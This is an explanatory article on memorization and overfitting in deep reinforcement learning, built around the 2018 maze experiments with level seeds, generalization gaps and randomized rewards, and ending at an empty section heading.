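# Maze and gridworld experiments on memorization in deep reinforcement learning agents

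## Levels, seeds and what it means for an agent to memorize

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. By 2018 such agents had beaten strong players at Go and matched human scores on many Atari video games, and several groups of researchers were asking whether the agents had learned skills that carry over to new situations or only how to handle the situations they had practised in. Randomly generated mazes are useful for testing this because a computer can produce as many as an experimenter needs. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a fixed set of mazes and found that agents with perfect scores on those mazes could fail on new ones.

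### An agent in a maze

The maze in that study is a small grid that holds walls, five objects and the agent. Two objects give a reward of +1 each, two give −1 each, and the fifth, a key, gives 0.1 and ends the game. At each step the agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays still. Walking into a wall gives −0.01, and failing to take the key within 200 steps gives −1. The highest possible total is therefore 2.1, which the agent gets by collecting both +1 objects and then the key.

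The state consists of the walls, the remaining objects and the agent's position at a given moment. After each action, the environment returns a number called the reward. An episode runs from the start until the agent takes the key or runs out of time, and the episode reward is the unweighted sum of all rewards in it. The policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. In these mazes, it assigns a probability to each of the five actions, and the agent picks one at random according to those probabilities.

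Zhang and colleagues let the agent observe the entire grid. In other experiments, it sees only the nearby cells, which is called partial observability. Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that this makes the task harder because the same view, such as a door, can occur in many places, and each place may require a different action.

Rewards often arrive long after the actions that made them possible. Going left at a junction earns nothing by itself, even if a diamond lies ten steps down that corridor. Learning algorithms deal with this by estimating the value of each state, which is the total reward that the agent can expect from there onwards if it keeps to its current policy. The total usually gives less weight to later rewards:

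return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here the discount factor, γ, is slightly below 1. In Murphy's example γ is 0.99, and a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the shorter route has a small advantage. Experimenters nevertheless report the undiscounted episode reward, so the agent learns to maximize a slightly different quantity from the one they score it on. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) note in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that Atari agents generally score better when trained with a discount.

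A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable weights, and learning means changing the weights. Zhang and colleagues used a method called A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), which Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The network has two outputs. One, the actor, is the policy. The other, the critic, is an estimate V of the value of the current state. After a short run of k steps the algorithm compares the outcome with the critic's estimate:

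advantage = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(state after k steps) − V(starting state)

Suppose the critic estimated a state's value at 0.8, and the agent then collected a diamond, for a reward of 1, and arrived in a state with an estimated value of 0.1. Leaving the discount aside, the advantage is 1 + 0.1 − 0.8 = 0.3. Because this is positive, the algorithm changes the weights to make the action more probable in that state. A negative advantage would make it less probable. The algorithm also corrects the critic's estimate. Several workers do this in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and update one shared set of weights. A small entropy bonus rewards the policy for keeping its action probabilities spread out, which discourages it from settling too early on a single action.

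This procedure does not require the agent to learn about mazes in general. It makes an action more probable in the states where that action led to reward, and any change to the weights that has this effect is sufficient.

### Seeds as a training set

Computers make "random" mazes with a pseudo-random number generator, which computes an irregular-looking sequence of numbers from a starting number called the seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence, and so the same maze. Each such maze is called a level, and Zhang and colleagues used each level's id number as its seed. They used one set of ids for training and a separate set for testing. During training, an extra worker repeatedly copied the latest weights and played the test levels, but it sent no updates back, so the agent never learned from those levels.

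The practice of testing on held-out data comes from supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples such as photographs tagged with what they show. If the network does well on the photographs it trained on and badly on the held-out ones, it has learned peculiarities of the training set. In reinforcement learning, a finite set of seeds can take the place of the training photographs. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, argue that seeds are the only way to separate training from testing in a simulator, because a simulator is a deterministic program and chance enters it only through the seed. An agent that trains long enough on a fixed seed will exhaust the variety that seed provides, and they call memorization inevitable in that case.

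Unlike a photograph, a level provides much more than a single example. Five actions over ten steps allow 5¹⁰ different sequences of moves, almost ten million, and many of them lead to different states. So an agent with only ten training levels can gather a great deal of experience, but it lacks experience of how levels differ. Murphy therefore distinguishes generalizing across the states of one environment from generalizing across environments. Theorists describe the second problem as a contextual decision process, in which the seed is a "context" that stays constant within an episode and changes between episodes.

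The number of training seeds controls how much an agent could gain from memory. With ten levels, the agent sees each one repeatedly. If it instead meets a new level in every episode, it cannot overfit to any subset of them, as Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) point out in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*.

### The generalization gap

With two pools of levels, an experimenter can put a number on the difference. Let R(i) be the agent's episode reward on level i, averaged over several plays if chance affects the result. For N training levels and M test levels,

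generalization gap = (1/N) Σ R(training level i) − (1/M) Σ R(test level j)

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau calculate the gap by subtracting an agent's average on the test levels from its average on the training levels. An agent that averages 2.1 on the training levels and 0.6 on the test levels has a gap of 1.5. They use 100 test seeds throughout.

Two conditions make the number meaningful. Both pools must come from the same generator with the same settings, since otherwise the test levels might be harder. The agent must also do no further learning on the test levels, which researchers call zero-shot evaluation. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018), a benchmark based on the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games, did not follow the second rule. It separated training from test levels but allowed an agent a million steps of practice on each test level, to measure how fast it could adapt.

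Even when both conditions hold, the gap can mislead on its own. An agent that moves at random does equally badly everywhere and has a gap of about zero, so Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recommend using the gap to supplement the test reward. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, proposes measuring a random player's reward on the same levels and comparing both the training and test rewards with that baseline. The experiments used Procgen, a suite of video games whose levels also come from seeds. In one of these games, heist, trained agents averaged 2.88 on unseen levels and a random player 3.15, a difference within the margin of error. Longer training raised the agents' reward on the training levels to 6.94, about twice the random player's 3.54, but did not improve their reward on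 unseen levels. In the 2018 mazes the random baseline is below zero, because a random agent will usually incur the time penalty.

Keshari also found that the result depends on how the agent chooses actions from the network's output. In the game miner, agents that sampled actions from the policy's probabilities scored 5.93 on unseen levels, five times the random player's 1.17. When the same networks always took the most probable action, they scored 0.60, worse than the random player. A gap therefore depends on the rule for choosing actions as well as on the network. Zhang and colleagues' maze agents sampled their actions from the probabilities.

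### Two ways to earn the same reward

An agent overfits when it earns high reward on the training levels but clearly lower reward on the test levels, which an experimenter can measure. Memorization concerns how the agent succeeds. An agent has memorized a level if its success there depends on information that is specific to that level and useless on others.

To illustrate the difference, a generator could build rooms of five cells by five. It puts the agent in the middle, a block in one of the corners and a diamond two cells to the left or right of the agent, or two cells above or below it. Taking the diamond gives a reward of +1 and ends the episode, and running out of time gives a reward of −1. The agent trains on three levels and is tested on a fourth.

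One agent works like a lookup table that lists the moves that succeeded in each room, indexed by the position of the block. The other agent locates the diamond and walks to it.

| Level | Block | Diamond | Lookup table | Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | top left | left | left, left: +1 | left, left: +1 |
| 2 (training) | top right | above | up, up: +1 | up, up: +1 |
| 3 (training) | bottom left | right | right, right: +1 | right, right: +1 |
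| 4 (test) | bottom right | below | right, right, then stuck: −1 | down, down: +1 |

In the fourth room the lookup table has no matching entry. If the agent falls back on the most similar one, the entry for the other bottom corner, it ends up against the right-hand wall and stays there until time runs out. Its generalization gap is 2, while the navigator's is 0. The two agents make the same moves and earn the same rewards on the training levels, so nobody could tell them apart there. A3C could produce either agent. Going left earned a reward in room 1, so the update makes going left more probable there, and the advantage is the same whether the network has linked that move to the diamond or to the block in the corner.

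A gap does not prove memorization. Suppose a third agent walks towards any diamond to its left, to its right or above it, but never learned to go down because no training level required it. It too fails in room 4 and has a gap of 2. Yet it has stored nothing about any particular room, and its rule would work in every new room where the diamond is not below it. It fails because its training levels were too few to cover the task. A gap of zero does not rule out memorization either, since an agent might retain details of its training levels and also navigate properly. To establish memorization, an experimenter needs a task in which no general rule could earn the training reward.

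Real games can reward memory even cruder than a lookup table. Nichol and colleagues wrote a script called JERK that ignores the screen. It tries simple movements, tracks the rewards and replays the most successful sequences more and more often. Over a million steps on each Sonic test level, JERK averaged 1,904 points. PPO, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm whose neural network takes the screen as input, averaged 1,489 with the same amount of practice. JERK scored higher even though the benchmark randomly delayed some of the player's actions by a fraction of a second. Both scored far below human players, who averaged 7,438.

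In 2018 the usual way of testing agents could not reveal whether they had memorized their levels. Researchers mostly scored an agent on the same environments it had trained in, so there was no gap between training and test scores, whatever the agent had learned. Nichol and colleagues compared this to training on the test set. Researchers who used Atari games knew that a memorized sequence of moves could score well, because every game started in the same state and contained no chance events, and they had added randomness in response. But hardly anyone had checked whether that randomness would stop a neural network from memorizing its levels or expose one that had.

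## The 2018 maze experiment: perfect training reward, failure on new mazes

Testing this requires a game whose levels the experimenter can control. Atari games offer little of that control because their simulators weren't built for research on learning agents. Zhang and colleagues wrote a maze game with numbered levels, like those of a commercial video game, and trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 of them.

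### The mazes

The game has three versions. BASIC is an empty room of 9 × 9 cells. BLOCKS is a 13 × 13 room with eight single-cell obstacles placed at random. TUNNEL is also 13 × 13, but has continuous, randomly generated internal walls with corridors between them. In every version, the generator ensures that the agent can reach all the valuable objects.

The same five objects appear throughout: a red and a blue diamond (+1 each), a bomb and a thunderbolt (−1 each) and the key (0.1). The agent takes an object by stepping onto its cell, which removes the object from the maze. Taking the key ends the episode, so an agent that takes it early misses any diamonds still in the maze. Moving carries no penalty, so a 20-step route and a 190-step route that collect the same objects earn the same episode reward.

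It helps to know what different episodes are worth when reading the results. Leaving aside the small penalty for walking into walls, except in the last row, the rewards are:

| What the agent does | Episode reward |
|---|---|
| Takes both diamonds, then the key | 2.1 |
| Takes one diamond, then the key | 1.1 |
| Takes both diamonds but never reaches the key | 1.0 |
| Takes only the key | 0.1 |
| Takes nothing before the 200 steps run out | −1.0 |
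| Pushes against a wall for all 200 steps | −3.0 |

An object's value does not depend on where it lies or on which level it is in. One general rule therefore solves every maze: collect the diamonds, avoid the bomb and the thunderbolt, and finish at the key. (In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues removed this regularity by flipping the signs of rewards at random.)

### What the agent observes and how it trains

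The agent receives the whole maze as an image with several channels, each a grid the size of the maze that marks where one kind of thing is. The walls, the agent and the individual objects have separate channels, so the agent does not have to learn to recognize a diamond from coloured pixels. Missing information cannot explain a failure in a new maze, because the agent sees everything that matters in the level.

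Most of the agents used a convolutional network, or ConvNet, which applies the same small filters everywhere in the image. For each run, Zhang and colleagues picked the network at random from a list of five. The smallest had two layers with 11 filters each, and the largest had five layers with 64 filters each. The filters were two or three cells wide.

The learning algorithm is A3C. Four workers play one episode after another on levels from the training pool, and each updates the shared weights at least once every 15 steps. A fifth worker plays the test levels. It runs almost the same program but never updates the weights.

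The test worker runs throughout training, so it produces a curve of test reward alongside the training curve. Zhang and colleagues smoothed the curves with a moving average over a window of 200, because rewards in deep reinforcement learning fluctuate much more than errors in supervised learning. The paper doesn't give the discount factor or the number of test levels, so anyone rebuilding the experiment will have to choose them.

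Zhang and colleagues did 20 training runs for each setting because deep reinforcement learning sometimes fails completely after an unlucky choice of initial weights, and they wanted to filter out such cases. The runs differed in their initial network weights and in two randomly drawn settings. Each run drew its initial learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, from the range 0.00001 to 0.05, and its weight for the entropy bonus from 0.0001 to 0.05. The draws were uniform on a logarithmic scale, so a learning rate between 0.0001 and 0.001 was as likely as one between 0.001 and 0.01. They then ranked the runs by their reward on the training levels and averaged the best few.

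### Results in the empty room

For BASIC mazes the paper gives numbers, each the average of the best three runs:

| Training levels | Training reward | Test reward | Generalization gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 |

The four groups of agents did equally well in training. On new mazes, the agents trained on ten levels earned less than 0.1, the reward for ignoring the diamonds and going straight to the key, while the agents trained on 10,000 levels earned the maximum. Both groups used the same algorithm and the same list of networks.

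The 2.1 in the last row is evidence of a general skill, because chance overlap between the two pools of levels cannot account for it. If the outer wall takes up the border of the 9 × 9 room, 7 × 7 cells are free, and the five objects can be placed in 49 × 48 × 47 × 46 × 45 ways, or about 229 million. If the generator places them uniformly, the chance that a new level has the same object layout as one of the 10,000 training levels is about 1 in 23,000. With more free cells, the chance would be smaller.

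The score of 1.2 after training on 100 levels is harder to interpret, because two kinds of failure could produce the same average. An agent that had learned an incomplete rule and applied it everywhere could get 1.2 by collecting one diamond and the key in most mazes. An agent with a good rule that breaks down in some mazes could get the same score by playing perfectly in two thirds of the mazes and averaging −0.6 in the rest, for instance by getting stuck. Cobbe and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in CoinRun, a platform game they built later in 2018 to measure generalization. Its only reward is a fixed amount for reaching a coin at the end of the level, so the average reward shows what share of levels the agent completes.

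### Larger rooms and corridors

The results for BLOCKS and TUNNEL appear only as graphs, so they cannot be compared exactly with the BASIC numbers. The learning curves also average the best five runs instead of the best three. The main difference is that agents need more training levels in the harder mazes. Zhang and colleagues report that agents needed more than 1,000 levels for TUNNEL, whereas 1,000 were enough for a test reward of 2.0 in BASIC.

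They also write that 100 levels are enough in BASIC to bring the test reward close to the reward on training levels, which they had measured with some added randomness. This is hard to reconcile with their own figures of 1.2 and 2.1, which differ by almost one diamond. The figures are more reliable, and they suggest that an agent needs between 100 and 1,000 levels even in an empty room.

Corridors plausibly make the task harder to learn from few examples. In an empty room, an agent can nearly always walk towards the diamond it wants, but in a tunnel maze the right first step may lead away from the diamond and depends on walls many cells away. The training levels therefore have to vary the walls as well as the positions of the objects. The experiment does not completely isolate this effect, because the TUNNEL mazes also have about twice as many cells as the BASIC ones. Comparing TUNNEL with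 BLOCKS, which has the same size, is a cleaner test of the walls' effect.

### More training on the same levels

There is little reason to expect longer training to help the agents trained on ten levels do better on new mazes. They had already earned all the reward available in their training levels, but their reward on new mazes was still below zero, like that of an agent that moves at random.

Further training offers little because A3C's advantages stay close to zero once the agent collects the full reward in every training maze and the critic predicts this correctly. The discount still slightly favours shorter routes, and the entropy bonus still spreads out the action probabilities. But no reward in the ten training mazes depends on how the agent would behave in a new one, so any later change in test reward is a side effect.

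Keshari's results for the Procgen game heist fit this account, because longer training raised the reward only on training levels. In CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues trained every agent for 256 million steps, whatever the number of training levels, so longer training cannot explain why agents with more levels scored better.

### What choosing the best runs can distort

Mnih and colleagues had set a precedent for reporting only the best runs when they introduced A3C. They trained 50 models with different learning rates on each of several Atari games and plotted the average of the best five. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) criticized this practice as potentially misleading.

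Part of the problem is a statistical effect called maximization bias, which *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes in detail. If an experimenter measures 100 equally good settings with some random error, the highest measurement will probably come from a lucky setting and overstate how good it is. Trying 1,000 settings makes the overstatement larger, although the algorithm has not changed.

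In the maze study this bias can only be small, because no episode can earn more than 2.1 and an agent cannot average 2.1 over many episodes by luck. The training scores in the table are real, but they come from the best three of 20 runs, so they do not show how often A3C succeeds. If 15 of the 20 runs had learned nothing, the published average would be the same. Some runs probably did fail, since the learning rates ranged over a factor of 5,000.

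Selecting runs by training score affects the test scores less, since the test levels played no part in the choice. If two runs both reach 2.1 in training and one does far better on new mazes, ranking them by training score doesn't favor the better one. A researcher without any test levels would similarly keep the agents with the best training scores, and −0.1 is a fair estimate of how those agents would perform in a new maze.

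The three-run average is a less reliable guide to the best that A3C can do with ten training mazes. Some of the 17 runs left out of the average may have generalized better, perhaps because a large entropy bonus kept them from fitting those mazes so closely. As *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* emphasizes, showing that an algorithm fails with every setting is much harder than showing that it can fail, because critics can always point to untried settings. The maze study establishes that agents with perfect training scores can fail on new mazes, but a stronger claim would need the test scores of all 20 runs.

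A third pool of levels, used for validation, would also have helped. The experimenters could have chosen runs by their reward on that pool and kept the test pool for the final measurement. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, recommend validation for a related problem. They studied simulated control tasks where an agent trains and is scored on a single task and its performance rises and falls during training. Common ways of picking a policy from a run, such as keeping the last one, often gave a policy considerably worse than the best. Using separate validation episodes to choose gave one closer to the best.

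### The missing error bars

The published averages come without any measure of spread, although at least three things could have shifted them. The runs differ from one another. The test levels are a sample, and another sample might have been easier. The training levels are also a sample, and with only ten of them, the results could depend a good deal on which ten the generator produced.

Henderson and colleagues showed how much results can vary between runs. They trained one algorithm ten times to control HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed, then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The difference between the two average learning curves was statistically significant (p = 0.0016). The averages in the maze study come from three runs, which also had different settings.

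The effect of the test sample is easier to estimate. The agent that earns 2.1 in two thirds of new mazes and −0.6 in the others has a reward standard deviation of about 1.3 from maze to maze. The standard error of its average would be about 0.13 on 100 test levels and about 0.013 on 10,000. So sampling error could not turn a true average of 2.1 into −0.1, even with a small test pool, but it could easily produce a difference of 0.1.

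The overall rise in test reward, from −0.1 to 2.1, is better supported than the smaller differences in the table. It covers most of the range between doing nothing useful and playing perfectly, and the reward increases at every step. A second batch of runs, which included larger ConvNets, gave nearly the same test rewards: −0.3, 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1. The two batches differ by 0.2 at 10 levels and at 100 levels, which shows roughly how much the results can vary between batches. It is therefore uncertain whether training on 10,000 levels is really better than training on 1,000 in the empty room.

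Cobbe and colleagues dealt with all three sources of variation a few months later. They repeated their main CoinRun experiment five times with new training levels each time, averaged every score over 10,000 episodes and plotted the standard deviation. Reporting practice changed more slowly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) still found that most published comparisons ignored the uncertainty from using few runs, and called for intervals instead of single numbers. According to *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026), the standard practice is now to use 5 to 20 random seeds and report the mean and standard deviation.

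### One learning algorithm

All the agents learned with A3C. Charniak (2020) noted in *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes* that the maze study varied the settings widely but used only this one basic method. His own experiments show that the choice of method can matter. He used an open 7 × 7 grid with one goal, trained agents on between 1 and 16 combinations of start and goal, and tested them with goals in cells that had never held a goal in training. Agents trained with deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate, solved 5 to 9% of the new problems. Agents trained with REINFORCE, an older method that, like A3C, adjusts action probabilities directly, solved 18 to 28%.

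Charniak traced the difference largely to how the agents chose their actions. In an unfamiliar grid, the highest estimate in one cell might be for moving up, and in the cell above it for moving down. An agent that always follows the highest estimate then moves back and forth between the two cells until time runs out. An agent that samples its actions eventually leaves the loop. The 2018 maze agents also sampled their actions, so this weakness does not explain why they failed after training on ten levels.

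Exploration, or how an agent tries actions whose results it does not yet know, could also have changed the outcome. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, compared two exploration strategies on a 5 × 5 grid. The agents always started in one corner during training and in a different corner during the test. They stored a separate value for each action in each cell and used no neural network. One group mostly took the action that looked best and occasionally a random one. The other favoured actions it had rarely tried in the current cell. Both groups soon found the best route from the training corner. The second group did so reliably from the test corner too, while the first did worse there and varied widely over 100 runs.

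That test is easier than the one in the maze study, because the agent could have visited the second corner during training. The agent in the 2018 study could not turn one maze into another, since it could remove objects but not rearrange them or move the walls. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) calls such situations unreachable. In that paper, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues found that exploration can help even in unreachable situations. They trained deep Q-learning agents in Four Rooms, a grid of four rooms joined by doorways, where the agent sees the entire layout. Adding a small share of random moves to the training data slightly improved the agents' performance on unseen layouts and left it virtually unchanged on the training layouts. They got a larger improvement by letting the agent explore freely at the start of each training episode before pursuing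 the goal. An A3C agent that explored more widely might also have scored above −0.1 after training on the same ten mazes.

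## Random rewards: a test that only memory can pass

An agent that fails on new mazes may have memorized its training mazes or learned a general rule with gaps in it. To tell the two apart, Zhang and colleagues built levels in which no general rule could earn the training reward. They adapted the idea from an experiment on image classifiers that three of them had worked on.

### Image classifiers trained on random labels

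Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard networks on photographs after replacing every label with a random one. The labels stayed fixed, so a picture of a frog might be labeled "truck" every time it appeared in training. Nothing in the picture predicts that label, so a network can get it right only by memorizing the label for that picture.

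They used two collections of photographs. CIFAR10 has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and ImageNet has about 1.28 million in a thousand classes. Without any regularizers, the results were:

| Network and images | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
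| Inception V3, ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Networks trained on random labels had test accuracy no better than chance. The experimenters used the same learning rate and other settings for true and random labels, and fitting the random ones took only a small constant factor longer. The networks could even fit images made of random pixels.

These results undermined a common explanation of why networks do well on new data. According to that explanation, a learning method generalizes if it can produce only a limited range of functions, because a function from a narrow range is unlikely to fit many examples by luck. One measure of the range is Rademacher complexity. For n examples xᵢ with random labels σᵢ of +1 or −1, it is

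complexity = average over random labellings of [ the largest value of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) that any function h in the range reaches ]

The complexity is near 0 if no function matches random labels better than chance, and it is 1 if every labelling is matched by some function. A standard theorem guarantees that the test error is at most the training error plus the complexity plus a small term. If the complexity is close to 1, this guarantee is useless, because no error rate can exceed 1. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) makes the same point in reverse, that the networks would have had a high training error on random labels if they had been limited to simple functions.

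Zhang, Bengio and colleagues also proved that a simple network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n examples with d input values each. The first d weights project the examples onto a line, giving each its own position. Each of the n hidden units switches on just before one of these positions. The experimenter can then set the output weights in order along the line, so that each gives the next example its label without changing the output for earlier examples. For the CIFAR10 images, which the experimenters cropped to 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, the formula gives 102,352 weights, compared with 1.65 million in the small Inception network.

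Regularizers made less difference than many researchers expected. Inception V3 still fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels when trained with dropout, which randomly disables units, and weight decay, which penalizes large weights. But weight decay stopped AlexNet, an older network, from fitting random labels on CIFAR10.

### Patterns before noise

A network that can memorize may not do so when the data contain a pattern. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network 100 times, each time from a different starting point and for one pass through the data. With real images, the network got some examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time, which suggests that the easy ones share patterns. When the researchers replaced the images with noise, the examples differed in difficulty no more than chance would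 predict.

They also trained networks on data in which only some of the labels were random. Accuracy on separate, correctly labelled images peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then fell as the network fitted the random labels. So the network learned the common patterns first and the exceptions later. Dropout slowed the fitting of random labels without reducing accuracy on real data, so a regularizer can hinder memorization more than it hinders useful learning.

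Memorizing labels does little to determine how a network behaves on other images. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 convolutional networks on the same random CIFAR10 labels, each from different initial weights. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images, but they contradicted one another on new images even as they became increasingly confident. Networks trained on true labels largely agreed on new images.

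Attri and Guth also found that the networks do not store each label separately. As the training set grew, the number of passes needed to fit 95% of the random labels fell towards a limit of about 35. If each label were stored separately, adding unrelated examples should not change the number of passes. Arpit and colleagues had found that fitting noise took more passes as the training set grew. They used a fully connected network and images of handwritten digits, so the effect may depend on the type of network or its spare capacity.

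Some memorization happens even when all the labels are correct. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) trained a network on the true ImageNet labels and attached an extra layer that had to predict a fixed random label for each image. Only the extra layer learned from the random labels. By the end of training it predicted about 70% of them, so the main network's output must have contained enough detail to distinguish individual training images. The extra layer could not do this when attached to an untrained network. Training the main network to suppress such detail raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 percentage points but lowered it on CIFAR-100, another image dataset. Memorization can therefore accompany good generalization and sometimes help it.

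### How the maze version works

Zhang and colleagues had reason to doubt that these results would carry over to deep reinforcement learning. Overfitting might be less of a problem there because the networks are usually smaller than image classifiers and the agents see far more distinct states than there are levels. In a BASIC maze with 49 free cells, the agent can be in any of those cells, and each of the four objects other than the key is either present or gone. That allows up to 49 × 2⁴ = 784 states per level, or nearly eight million for 10,000 levels.

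To find out, they changed the rewards in the training levels. For each of the five objects, the game flips the sign of the reward with probability p. The level id is the seed for these flips, so an object's reward has the same sign every time the agent plays that level.

The game then rescales the rewards so that the best possible total remains 2.1. Suppose that in one level the red diamond, the bomb and the thunderbolt change sign, while the blue diamond and the key do not. Taking every object with a positive reward would now earn 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 3.1. The game multiplies all rewards by 2.1/3.1, so the blue diamond, the bomb and the thunderbolt are worth about 0.68 each, the key 0.07 and the red diamond −0.68. If all five rewards are negative, rescaling cannot bring the best total to 2.1, so the game draws the signs again.

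In the next level, the red diamond may be valuable and the bomb harmful. At p = 0.5, an object's appearance doesn't indicate whether its reward is positive or negative. The agent never observes the level id, but it sees the whole layout, and layouts vary so much that each one practically identifies its level. The agent can therefore earn the full reward only by memorizing which objects are valuable and which are harmful in each layout.

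The test levels keep their original rewards, so part of the gap between training and test scores is by design. The evidence of memorization in this experiment is the training reward rather than the gap.

### What the agents earned

The table gives the results for ConvNets in BASIC mazes, with the training reward first and the test reward second. As before, each number is the average of the best three runs.

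| Training levels | p = 0 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 / −0.1 | 2.1 / −0.3 | 2.1 / −0.8 | 2.1 / −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 / 1.2 | 2.1 / 0.9 | 2.1 / −0.3 | 2.1 / −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 1.1 | 2.0 / 0.3 | 2.0 / −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 / 2.1 | 1.6 / 1.5 | 1.2 / 0.5 | 1.2 / −0.1 |

At p = 0.5, the agents earned almost the maximum on up to 1,000 levels. On 10,000 levels they earned 1.2, a little more than half the maximum. An agent that could reach any object but had no memory of the signs would do best by going straight to the key, which earns roughly 0.06 on average (an estimate that does not appear in the paper). Before rescaling, a given object is about as likely to bring a gain as a loss (the odds are 16 to 15, because the game discards the all-negative pattern). Rescaling makes it unprofitable to collect objects without knowing their signs, because it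 enlarges the rewards most in levels where few objects are positive. Nearly all of the 2.0 earned on 1,000 levels, and most of the 1.2 on 10,000, must therefore come from memory.

The columns in between resemble the experiments with partly random labels. At p = 0.2, most diamonds are still good and most bombs still bad. An agent that followed only this rule would earn about 1.3 on the training levels, ignoring the rescaling, and 2.1 on the unchanged test levels. The agents trained on 10,000 levels earned 1.6 on the training levels and 1.5 on the test levels. They had learned much of the rule and some of the exceptions, and their test reward was 0.6 lower than without flips. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues saw the same in image classifiers. The networks fitted all the false labels and still learned from the true ones, but their test errors rose steadily with the share of false labels.

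A rough calculation from the test rewards at p = 0.5 also suggests that agents trained on 1,000 or more random levels could usually find their way in a new maze, even though their training had taught them nothing about which objects to collect. On an unchanged level, an agent that collects each of the four objects with equal probability and then takes the key earns 0.1 on average, because the gains and losses cancel out. Running out of time instead would lower its score by 1.1. If all four groups of agents chose objects this way, a score of −0.6 would mean that they failed to reach the key in about 64% of new mazes, and −0.1 that they failed in about 18%.

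Supervised networks can also learn something general from random labels. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that pre-training on such labels can help a network learn a later task, although it does harm under some conditions.

In the larger mazes, the agents again came close to the maximum when there were few training levels. Zhang and colleagues found random rewards hardest to fit in TUNNEL, but even with 10,000 TUNNEL levels, the agents earned far more in training than an agent moving at random.

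### How much the network has to store

The amount of information in the signs helps to explain why training reward falls at 10,000 levels. Five objects with two possible signs each allow 2⁵ = 32 patterns, or 31 once the all-negative one is discarded. At p = 0.5 these are equally likely, so memorizing the signs in one level takes log₂ 31 bits, or just under 5. That comes to about 50 bits for 10 levels, 5,000 for 1,000 levels and 50,000 for 10,000 levels.

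The agent can memorize slightly less than this. Even when the key has a negative reward, taking it reduces the return less than running out of time, so the agent hardly needs to memorize the key's sign. The other four objects require about 4 bits per level, or 40,000 bits for 10,000 levels. By comparison, the random labels for CIFAR10 contain 50,000 × log₂ 10 bits, about 166,000.

This count does not depend on the number of states, because the same five signs apply to all the states in a level, even if there are hundreds. A network that can already navigate only needs to combine that skill with the stored signs. This is probably why the agents memorized despite the huge number of states.

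Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can store about 0.785 bits of random labels per weight. The largest ConvNet in the standard maze experiments had just under 100,000 weights, if its outputs connect directly to its last convolutional layer. At the same rate it could store about 75,000 bits, so the signs of 10,000 levels would fill around two thirds of that capacity, and those of 1,000 levels about 7%. The smallest network, with perhaps 3,500 weights, would be too small even for 1,000 levels. These figures are rough, since a ConvNet learning from rewards may store information less efficiently than a Transformer learning from labels.

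Zhang and colleagues likewise attribute the drop at 10,000 levels to limited capacity. Larger ConvNets earned 1.6 there instead of 1.2, which supports this explanation. But limited training time on each level could also contribute. The learning curves cover a billion steps, or at least five million episodes, since each episode lasts at most 200 steps. Agents trained on ten levels could play each 500,000 times, while those trained on 10,000 levels might play each only 500 times, or somewhat more if their episodes were short.

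Capacity and time are also hard to separate. In Song and Ye's experiments, the time needed to memorize random labels rose exponentially with the share of the network's capacity they used. Their formula gives about 25 passes through the data when the labels use 7% of capacity, and more than 3,000 when they use half. A larger network may therefore earn more reward simply because it memorizes faster.

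### Randomized rewards in Cartpole and Thrower

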